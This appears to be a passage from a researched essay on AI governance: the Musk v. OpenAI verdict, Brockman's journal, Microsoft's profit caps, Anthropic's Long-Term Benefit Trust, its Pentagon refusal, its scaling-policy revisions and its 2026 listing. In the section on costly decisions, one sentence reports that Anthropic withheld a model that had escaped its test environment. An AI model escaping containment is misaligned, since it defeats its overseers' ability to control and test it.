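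OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in much of the money by donating it through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at firms such as Fidelity that take ownership of a gift and let the donor recommend where it goes. The judge answered that this view would make a great many charitable trusts harder to enforce. She ruled that both sides had enough evidence to need a trial, without deciding whether Musk's gifts had created a trust.

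### A verdict about dates

The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and the jury heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching the trust and of unjust enrichment, meaning that they had kept benefits they had no right to. He accused Microsoft of knowingly helping them. The trial did not cover his fraud claims, although the judge had also allowed those in January.

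Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit business, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit as much as $134 billion. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) puts the figure at up to $150 billion. The lower figure is about 3,500 times what he gave because he sought the profits from the alleged breach, not just the return of his gifts.

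The jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the trust claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. A claim was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, of the alleged harm before its cut-off date.

Musk had plenty of warning. Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk didn't reply to either, but after the announcement he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the business. In September 2020, 11 months before the earliest cut-off, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

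Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he realized how much only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The judge found no evidence that Altman had given Musk details of the profit caps or told him that the nonprofit had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the business. But the limitations period could start before Musk knew every detail.

On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have decided differently. She adopted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims that day, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The dismissal included the claim against Microsoft.

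The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. The Decoder (2026) reports that the verdict form shows the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and that the only real question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. But the jurors did not find that the two had stolen it, only that Musk had sued too late.

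Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but there is no clear public sign that he has. xAI filed a notice of appeal there in July 2026, but in a separate trade-secrets suit against OpenAI. An appeal by Musk would probably be difficult, because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. The judge made much the same point after the verdict (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

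Other claims remained after the verdict. The judge had set aside for later the claims by Musk's side that OpenAI violated competition law and engaged in false advertising. OpenAI also has counterclaims over what it calls Musk's "sham bid" for the company in 2025. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask for permission to appeal before these claims were resolved.

### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers obtained private notes that Brockman, now OpenAI's president, had kept in 2017. That autumn the founders had agreed that building AGI would take more money than donations could supply, but not on who would control a for-profit company. On September 20 Musk told the others either to leave and start something of their own or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit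 structure, and Brockman sent word that he would like to continue with it.

After a meeting on November 6, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a benefit corporation. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight over the change and thought Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting without Musk. Days later he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

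Taken literally, the line about commitment is Brockman's warning to himself against making a false promise. He testified that he never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Xu, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). His recorded assurances partly support him. He said he would "like" to continue with the structure, and in January 2018 he said OpenAI would "try [its] best" to keep it. Both statements are hedged, but a donor who had just threatened to stop paying could easily have taken them for promises, and Brockman's own notes suggest that he knew this.

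The judge thought that a jury could read the notes as evidence of intent to deceive. She discussed them mainly in connection with the fraud claim, which never reached the jury, so no court has ruled on what Brockman meant. Three months later, OpenAI had not done what the journal describes. In March 2019, it created a business that the nonprofit still controlled. Whether that counts as the conversion Brockman had called wrong depends on how effective the nonprofit's control was.

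In his journal, Brockman treats the conversion as a wrong to Musk, not to the public that OpenAI had promised to serve. He had also asked himself in September what would "take me to $1B". At the trial he testified that the mission was his first priority and that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Niebuhr's view does not imply that he was lying. As with Ford's five-day week, the cause and the financial interest favored the same choice, so his sincerity is hard to test.

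Brockman's notes record his doubts and ambitions, which also makes it easy to compare him unfairly with his colleagues. They may have had similar doubts and ambitions without writing them down.

### What Musk wanted in 2017

Musk had also considered a for-profit company, provided that he ran it. Altman testified that Musk insisted on complete control, saying he needed it only in the early days, but would not sign a contract that said so. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that the other founders asked Musk what would happen to this control when he died, and he suggested that he might pass it to his children. According to notes that Altman posted online, quoted by Finviz (2026), Musk said that he deserved a majority of the shares and wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars.

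Altman and Brockman had a strong motive to present him this way, but some of the evidence does not depend on their memories. Musk proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his car company, and use it as a "cash cow". *The truth Elon left out* (OpenAI, 2026) accuses him of cherry-picking Brockman's journal and shows that his filing omitted remarks he made in 2017 about moving from a nonprofit to a "B-corp" or a "C-corp" (an ordinary corporation). But Musk also said in those discussions that he wanted OpenAI to remain philanthropic, so he may have believed that a company he controlled would be philanthropic.

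Altman told the jury that the founders had not wanted one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". This is very close to Niebuhr's argument against strong rulers. Musk and the other founders readily applied this argument to each other, but they seem to have been slower to apply it to themselves.

### What the files add about money and control

The case also put on record some terms that outsiders had previously known mostly from leaks. The January ruling sets out the most Microsoft could receive for each of its main investments:

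| Year agreed | Investment | Most Microsoft could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

Microsoft could therefore earn $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, even before the yearly increases. A witness speaking for OpenAI said the partnership's total cap was "north of $250 billion". Yet in March 2019 Altman had told Musk that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". He may have meant that the investment was risky, but he did not mention how much investors could gain if it paid off.

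The files also show that the idea behind OpenAI's 2024 plan to end nonprofit control predates the board's dismissal of Altman by at least 21 months. In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, and one stated aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". The last phrase probably refers to tax law, under which a charity can lose its exemption if it enriches private parties, so the motive may have been partly defensive. The dismissal may still have strengthened the case for weakening the nonprofit.

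In March 2018, when Altman described his commercial plans to Microsoft, the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that its leaders could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### A rival as enforcer

Niebuhr did not expect an opposing power to have pure motives. Ford's workers wanted better pay, and their strike still restrained Ford. Musk had strong motives of his own. He founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, and in 2025 he led a group of investors in a $97 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's lawyers called his lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Even if they were right, his accusations could still be true.

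Musk's rivalry with OpenAI was useful to the public in some ways. He could afford a case that would have ruined most donors, and the case forced OpenAI's leaders to answer questions under oath. One result was Zico Kolter's testimony about the safety committee's record. The suit may also have helped keep the nonprofit in control, since OpenAI agreed to this two months after the judge's warning in March 2025, though nobody can separate Musk's influence from that of the attorneys general.

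A rival gains from harm to a competitor whether or not the public benefits. Musk asked for any damages to go to the nonprofit, but removing Altman and breaking up the business would have helped his own AI company, xAI, even if OpenAI's new leaders were less careful. A rival also has no reason to seek rules that would bind his own company. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, three months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose.

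The timing of Musk's suit points to another weakness. He had known the outline of OpenAI's business since 2019, but he had much more to gain from suing once he had a competing company. Perhaps he did learn the important facts late, as he says. In general, though, a competitor may take an interest in a charity's purpose only years after the charity has changed course, when the deadline for suing has passed. Deadlines are justified because investors and employees need to know that old disputes are over, but they make gradual change hard to police. A donor has little harm to show at the first step, and may miss the deadline while waiting for proof.

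Other donors may struggle to hold OpenAI to its promises. Gonzalez Rogers's ruling that Musk could sue does not bind other judges, and a donor would still have to prove that the gift came with conditions. Everyone else whom OpenAI promised to benefit could rely only on the attorneys general of California and Delaware. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's suit, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, and both states had settled with OpenAI six months before the trial. In Niebuhr's terms, a rival power such as Musk had not removed the need for a government above it. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, so Bonta could probably still challenge the 2019 transfer of the nonprofit's technology. But he agreed not to object to the restructuring that followed, so he seems unlikely to try unless he learns that OpenAI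 withheld something important from him.

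## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock market listing

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME. When they started Anthropic in 2021, they planned to have a small group of outsiders elect most of the directors instead of putting a charity above the company. As a result, no attorney general supervises Anthropic's mission, while two supervise OpenAI's. An early version of this group, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the company's first investment documents. In 2023 Anthropic replaced it with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

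### Shares that carry votes but no money

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic called the trust "a different kind of stockholder". The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step depended on time passing or on Anthropic raising a set amount of money, but the trust was due to have its majority within four years regardless. The trust gained this power in steps because Anthropic wanted time to correct an experimental design and thought a young company works best with few people to consult.

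The lawyers describe the financial claim attached to Class T as "very small", but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for the stock market listing, says there is none. The trustees own no Anthropic shares, and the company pays them only for their time. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although Anthropic's board chose the first five. They must also consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees, so Amodei can advise on who supervises him but has no vote.

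Anthropic has to notify the trust before it takes certain important steps. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis by AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, found that the trust had to receive five calendar days' notice before a sale of shares carrying half or more of the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) adds the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model to the list. The notice requirement does not let the trustees veto a step, but they would have five days to persuade the directors they had elected, or to replace them.

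The trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. This puts the trustees in a better position than OpenAI's outside directors in 2023, who complained that management kept them uninformed. But the trustees depend on the company for resources, and they have to know what to ask for.

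Anthropic expected the trust to deal with extreme events and stay out of ordinary business. For instance, the trust would make sure that the company's leaders had reasons to test models for catastrophic risks before hurrying to market. It would do this almost entirely by choosing directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), could find no explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board the final say over whether to release a dangerous model.

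Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that even directors elected by the trust owe duties to stockholders. TIME inferred that these directors could probably not act as drastically as OpenAI's directors did in dismissing Sam Altman. That inference seems too strong, because a majority of almost any board can dismiss a chief executive, and the directors of a public benefit corporation may cite the mission as a reason. But unlike OpenAI's directors, they would have to give some weight to investors' losses.

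### Seats that stayed empty

The trust was slow to use the power it had.

| Seat | Available from | Filled | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Autumn 2023 | May 2024 | Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent |
| Second | July 2024 | May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix |
| Third | November 2024 | February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official and finance chief of Microsoft |
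| Fourth, on an enlarged board of seven | Not public | April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
| Kreps's old seat | May 2026 | Still empty in October 2026 | None |

The trust could have had a majority on Anthropic's board in November 2024. It got one about 17 months later, in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment had given trust-appointed directors most of the seats. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, ending the trust's majority after little more than a month.

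An even split favoured management, because the chief executive breaks a tied vote if he is also a director and has no conflict of interest. From May, Amodei could outvote the trust's three directors with the support of his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and of Yasmin Razavi, the investors' director. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but he could have broken one over most questions about products or safety.

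The delays could have innocent explanations. People qualified to direct a large AI company often run businesses that buy from it or compete with it, and the trustees may have preferred leaving a seat empty to filling it badly. But investors with the right to appoint most of the board would have been very unlikely to wait 17 months to use it.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story about the prospectus, reports that two directors chosen by the trust, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee. The trust therefore had some influence over who examined the company's risks, although neither man had made his career in AI.

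### From AI safety to central banking

The first five trustees were close to the community that Anthropic came from. Paul Christiano founded an AI alignment research centre, and Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah ran global development and health organizations. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

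Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in the spring of 2024, before he joined the US government. The trust then had three members until June 2025, when it added Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank. In January 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, joined, while Bahl and Robinson left (Anthropic, 2026). Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs in October.

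Only Shah remains of the original five trustees. The Trust was designed for five but appears never to have had more than four since Matheny left, and for long periods it had three. A vacancy matters more on a small body because, with three trustees, two can decide who joins and whose term to renew.

Since Christiano's departure, no new trustee has been an AI safety specialist, although Anthropic still lists that expertise first in its description of the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This does not necessarily make it weaker, since Bernanke has more experience than any AI researcher of supervising powerful institutions during a crisis, and his reputation does not depend on Anthropic's approval. But trustees without technical training depend more on the company to tell them when a model is dangerous.

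Cuéllar's departure is more troubling. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August 2026, after about seven months, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He may have been an excellent trustee and an obvious choice for the job. But Anthropic forbids trustees to own shares so that they have nothing to gain from pleasing the company, and the prospect of a senior post there undermines that safeguard.

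### Was the trust powerless?

Before the trust had announced any appointment to the board, AI Lab Watch argued that it might be powerless. Anthropic had said that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but had not said how large. It had also not published the trust agreement, which sets out the trustees' powers. If a few investors could easily reach the threshold, the trustees might avoid offending them, so the investors would never need to vote. AI Lab Watch suspected that Anthropic was keeping the details private because they would look bad.

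TIME pointed to Amazon and Google, which had invested about $6 billion between them, as obvious candidates to help reach the voting threshold. Israel replied that neither company owned voting shares, so their stakes would not count. But excluding those stakes also meant that founders, employees and venture capital firms needed less stock to reach the threshold than it seemed. If non-voting shares made up 30% of the company, for example, voting shares amounting to 52.5% of all shares would carry 75% of the votes.

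AI Lab Watch then obtained the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding charter, from the state of Delaware. The thresholds were in it. Until November 2025, shareholders could approve a change to the trust's powers in the certificate in either of two ways:

- with 75% of all the votes, leaving out the trust's own shares
- with simple majorities of the founders' voting shares, of the stock from the first investment round, and of the other investors' voting stock

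In November 2025 the overall threshold rose to 85%. The other route then required 75% of the founders' shares and 75% of the other investors' stock, but still only half of the first-round stock.

Anthropic's public description was therefore misleading, at least about the certificate. For the first two years, shareholders could act without a supermajority if the founders and both groups of investors agreed. This also let the founders veto any change that lacked a supermajority. Large outside investors could not easily abolish the trust against the founders' wishes, but the founders were among the people it was supposed to restrain.

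A change also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board, which protected the trust better as it filled more seats. On a full board of five with three trust-appointed directors, a change needed four votes, including at least two from the trust's appointees. On a board of seven with four appointees, it would need six votes, including at least three from appointees. But the trust left seats empty for the year after Kreps joined, when he was its only appointee among four directors. The other three made up exactly 75% of the board, so they could have approved a change without him if the rule counted only sitting directors.

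These thresholds governed amendments to the certificate. The trust agreement was a separate document and could have had easier amendment rules. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who had drafted the arrangement, wrote that the agreement, the certificate and the other main contracts all used "a single, harmonized set of processes" for important amendments. This suggests that the same percentages applied throughout, but outsiders could not check.

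By early October 2026, the certificate no longer let other shareholders override the trust, according to loops. Any such power had to be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still private, as was a voting agreement that might have affected whom the trust could appoint. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that Anthropic had still not disclosed the trust's terms. The prospectus appeared four days later, with new override rules and a class of stock that gave the founders 50.1% of the general vote.

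AI Lab Watch was right that nobody outside Anthropic could tell how strong the trust was. Three years is a long time for a company to promote a safeguard without disclosing its terms. The certificate gave less support to AI Lab Watch's stronger suspicion, that the trust was subordinate to investors. Under its terms, investors would find it hard to abolish the trust alone, but considerably easier with the founders' help.

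### To whom do the trustees answer?

Anthropic defended the override by arguing that a new kind of institution rarely works on the first attempt. It said somebody had to be able to correct the problem if the trustees proved foolish or the design had a serious flaw, and that a trust able to block every change to itself would be accountable to nobody. The required majorities rose over time because Anthropic expected to learn from experience while the stakes increased. Morley and colleagues add that the override protects stockholders from the trustees.

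Niebuhr would have accepted much of this. A committee that chose its own successors and that nobody could overrule would resemble the group of five people that Altman once proposed to let decide what was good for the world. AI Lab Watch also accepted that other groups might need some power over the trust, and objected mainly to the secrecy.

Someone should be able to correct the trustees, but the argument does not show that it should be the stockholders, who have the most to gain when the trustees give way. Anthropic could have given that power to a court, or required a judge to find that the trustees had abandoned their purpose before stockholders could vote. Investors might have refused such terms, although they accepted OpenAI's, which gave them no say over its directors.

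The rules for enforcing the trust agreement have a similar bias. The lawyers say that the company can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. AI Lab Watch feared that this would let these stockholders control the trustees, though there is a more ordinary explanation. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves a goal rather than particular beneficiaries, so the agreement has to name someone else who can sue if the trustees break its terms. On that reading, stockholders cannot sue merely because they dislike a decision.

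The more serious problem arises if the trustees become too friendly with management. The lawyers' list of enforcers includes no public official or other representative of the public. The company and its stockholders could sue trustees who damaged the business, but they would have little reason to sue trustees who neglected the mission while the share price rose. Frazier called the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

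### Looking for a costly decision

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's public record before the listing consists mostly of appointments and advice. An effective trust might leave little public evidence of its influence, however, because it could persuade management in private. Anthropic has made some decisions that appear to have cost it money, and the trust could in theory have been responsible for any of them.

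*Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) mentions that Anthropic once held back a model that had escaped its test environment. Withholding a finished product usually reduces sales, but Stan attributes the decision to the company, not the trustees.

In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new fund for charitable and similar spending, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). At the listing price, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. The board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set level. Kahn reports that the fund is separate from the trust. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the cost to shareholders depends on how much the fund eventually gives away. The formula gives everyone who cares about the fund a reason to want Anthropic to grow, which helps raise money but does not restrain the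 company.

### The refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic took its most expensive public stand against the US Defense Department, a customer with a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that could select and attack targets without human involvement. On February 26 Amodei publicly refused to drop them. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk.

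The contract was small for a company whose sales were then running at about $14 billion a year. The label was far more dangerous because it could frighten away other businesses that worked with the military, and Anthropic told the courts that it might lose billions of dollars. The refusal was popular with the public, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart within days. But Amodei could hardly have counted on that, so publicity is an unlikely motive for the refusal.

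Reports of the court outcome differ, partly because Anthropic brought two cases under different laws and won an interim ruling in one but lost an interim ruling in the other. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the supply chain label under the other law while it considered the case.

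The refusal put Anthropic's money and standing at risk, but there is no public evidence that the company would have given in without the trust as a check. Amodei announced and defended the policy himself. The trust had then appointed only three of the six directors, and there is no sign that its trustees demanded the refusal or threatened anyone who opposed it. Amodei may have known that the trustees would object if he gave in. But he seems to have held the position sincerely, so a company with the same chief executive and an ordinary board could well have refused too.

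Amazon and Google's lack of votes may have mattered more, because both sell services to the US government and had reasons to want a quick settlement, which they might have used votes to press for. Anthropic's public benefit status also gave the directors some legal cover for putting the two exceptions ahead of sales. These arrangements protected management's freedom to act on its conscience, which was fortunate in this case, but they would equally protect a less scrupulous chief executive.

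### The promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, two days before Amodei's refusal, Anthropic weakened one of its own restraints. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it had committed to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. In Version 3, it dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did, and instead promised regular public reports on risk and a list of safety goals.

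Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that the company stopping on its own would not help anyone if less careful rivals kept going. He could be right, though Niebuhr distrusted this kind of argument. The same thinking appears in the prospectus. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will accept further limits on its pace only if the whole industry accepts them too.

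An earlier revision had also made the policy easier to meet. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model against some employees who already had access to its systems. The company could defend the new standard as more realistic, but the change came at a convenient time for it.

These revisions are a better test of the trust than the Pentagon dispute, because here management wanted to loosen a limit and the trust had a formal role. Under the policy, the board must consult the trustees before approving changes but does not need their consent. Anthropic has not published what they advised. They may have agreed with Kaplan, obtained the new risk reports in exchange, or objected and lost. Either of the last two would show the trust acting independently of management, but only obtaining the reports would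 show it getting results.

The trustees could settle some of this without revealing trade secrets by publishing their advice on the February revision and any changes management made in response. They could do so in Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, which the company intends to publish every year (Anthropic, 2026). The contents page of the 2026 report lists a closing commentary from the trust.

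## Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing and the founders' votes

Anthropic went public in November 2026. The trust kept its right to elect most of the board, but the company's seven co-founders gained a majority of the votes on nearly everything else that shareholders decide. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the change was meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the change.

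### Five classes of shares

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. Two of them consist of a single share each, and three carry no claim on the company's money.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Same as Class A | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
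| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | A few limited matters |

The general vote covers whatever Anthropic puts to its shareholders as a whole, including mergers, shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Before the listing, those three were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and Yasmin Razavi.

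One of the trust's four seats also needs an extra approval. A diagram in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) shows this requirement but not who gives the approval. If the founders or the directors they elect hold this power, they could keep the seat empty, leaving three trust directors and three others. Before the listing, the chief executive broke such ties, so the approval requirement could determine who controls the board.

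### Who wins a vote

The founders would win a general vote by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A share were cast against them. Their real margin is larger because they also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund hold roughly a third of the company in non-voting shares, so the founders' combined 1.7 billion shares are probably about 14% of Class A. That would bring their total to around 57% of the general vote. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A votes will rarely change a result (Lichtenberg, 2026).

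A limited liability company (LLC) holds the founders' special share, and a majority of the founders who remain in the LLC decides how to vote it. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide. While all seven founders stay, this will be rare, because seven yes-or-no votes cannot tie unless someone abstains. The Amodeis then need two of the other five founders for a majority.

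None of this lets the founders choose or remove the trust's directors, who hold a majority of four votes out of seven on the board. Those directors could delay a model, refuse a contract or dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but he could probably stay on as a director because the founders control the vote for his seat.

The trustees themselves have less direct power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. Bilanz reported shortly before the filing that the trust could stop company decisions, but the trustees would normally have to do so through the directors they elect.

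The largest decisions need the agreement of both the trust's directors and the founders. Ending Anthropic's status as a PBC would require a charter amendment, which the directors could refuse to propose and the founders could vote down. Much the same is true of a merger. Outside shareholders could neither force nor prevent either change.

The trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board is a safeguard against management, but it has also excused the company from another safeguard. Nasdaq, where the shares trade, exempts a "controlled company" from some of its rules about independent directors, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. The trustees must also notify this committee in advance when they choose a new trustee, though the notice gives her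 no veto.

### Who can overrule the trust

An ordinary charter amendment could not remove the trust's powers without its consent. The trust's own directors would have to propose the amendment, and Delaware law gives a class of shares a separate vote on changes that would harm its rights. The trust is the only holder of Class T shares, so it could block the amendment. Overruling the trust therefore requires a special rule that bypasses both requirements.

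Commentators describe that rule differently, largely because Anthropic has changed it. AI Lab Watch took its thresholds from charters that Anthropic has since replaced. In early October 2026, loops could only presume that the private trust agreement let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Three weeks later, Mowshowitz read the prospectus and concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

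His account fits the new share classes better. Anthropic says Class E, the employees' stock, has a vote "only on certain limited matters", which Popular AI identifies as specified protections. All of Class A together also has less than half the votes, so outside investors can no longer reach an old-style supermajority by themselves unless the count excludes the founders' share.

Employees therefore appear to have replaced outside investors as the partner the founders need. This may be better for the public, since many employees know the technology and some presumably joined Anthropic because they worry about it. Some critics would regret the change, such as the law professor Jesse Fried, who complained to Fortune (2026) about guardians whom investors cannot easily remove.

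How well they protect the trust depends on what majority of employees the founders need, which Mowshowitz's summary does not give. A bare majority would be much easier to win than three-quarters. It also depends on whether employees vote in secret, since an engineer who has to vote openly against her chief executive may decide not to.

At OpenAI in 2023, the staff overrode the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic seems to have turned a similar power into a formal right. A vote is probably better, because it gives people time to hear both sides, whereas OpenAI's employees had to choose over a weekend with little information. But Anthropic's employees would also have money at stake. Suppose the trust's directors delayed a model and the share price fell by 30%. An employee with $2 million of stock would lose $600,000, and the founders could ask her to help overrule those directors.

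### After the founders leave

The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have been members of the LLC for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders keep all of the share's votes. When only three are left, two of them will be able to cast 50.1% of the general vote.

Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the controlling vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic. If all seven do so and keep the rest, they will together own slightly less than 2% of the company.

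When the founders' share ends, ordinary shareholders will gain real influence over the directors whom the trust does not elect, but only gradually. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election at a time. Companies once widely used this arrangement to fend off hostile takeovers. A buyer who took control of Anthropic's ordinary shares would still face a board majority elected by the trust, because Class T has no expiry date.

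Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. That would make the override more important, and it is unclear what would replace the founders' part in it. If the override lapsed along with their share, nobody inside the company could correct the trustees, who can serve any number of terms. If it passed to ordinary shareholders, the old worry about investors would return. Niebuhr expected any balance of power to need adjusting as the parties' strength changed, and Anthropic can already foresee one such change.

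Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't share its mission gets the Class T share. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protection is weak, because the PBC duty lets directors balance competing interests in almost any way they like, and no member of the public can enforce it.

### What Anthropic raised and what it owes

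The listing raised about $81 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies. With the extra shares that the underwriters (the banks handling the sale) had an option to buy, the total came to nearly $120 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion of it. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that the company already held $112 billion in cash at the end of June. It also had $19 billion in short-term investments. Adding these holdings to the expected proceeds gives about $248 billion, ignoring whatever the company has earned or spent since June.

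Its commitments are much larger. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz put all the computing commitments in the October filing at roughly $800 billion, and Zinner put those in the final prospectus at about $900 billion. Payments of $70.7 billion are due in the year after September 30.

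*Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was roughly $17 billion. At that pace the company would take in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due. Anthropic is in no immediate danger, because $248 billion would cover about three and a half years of payments at the same rate even if it had no revenue. But that would leave some $650 billion of commitments, which it can meet only if its revenue grows a great deal or investors supply more money.

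This wealth makes caution easier in one respect. If the board held back a new model for six months, Anthropic could still pay the approximately $35 billion that would fall due in that time. A company that depended on its next funding round might not survive such a delay. Anthropic would have far more trouble with several years of slow growth, which a serious safety problem might require.

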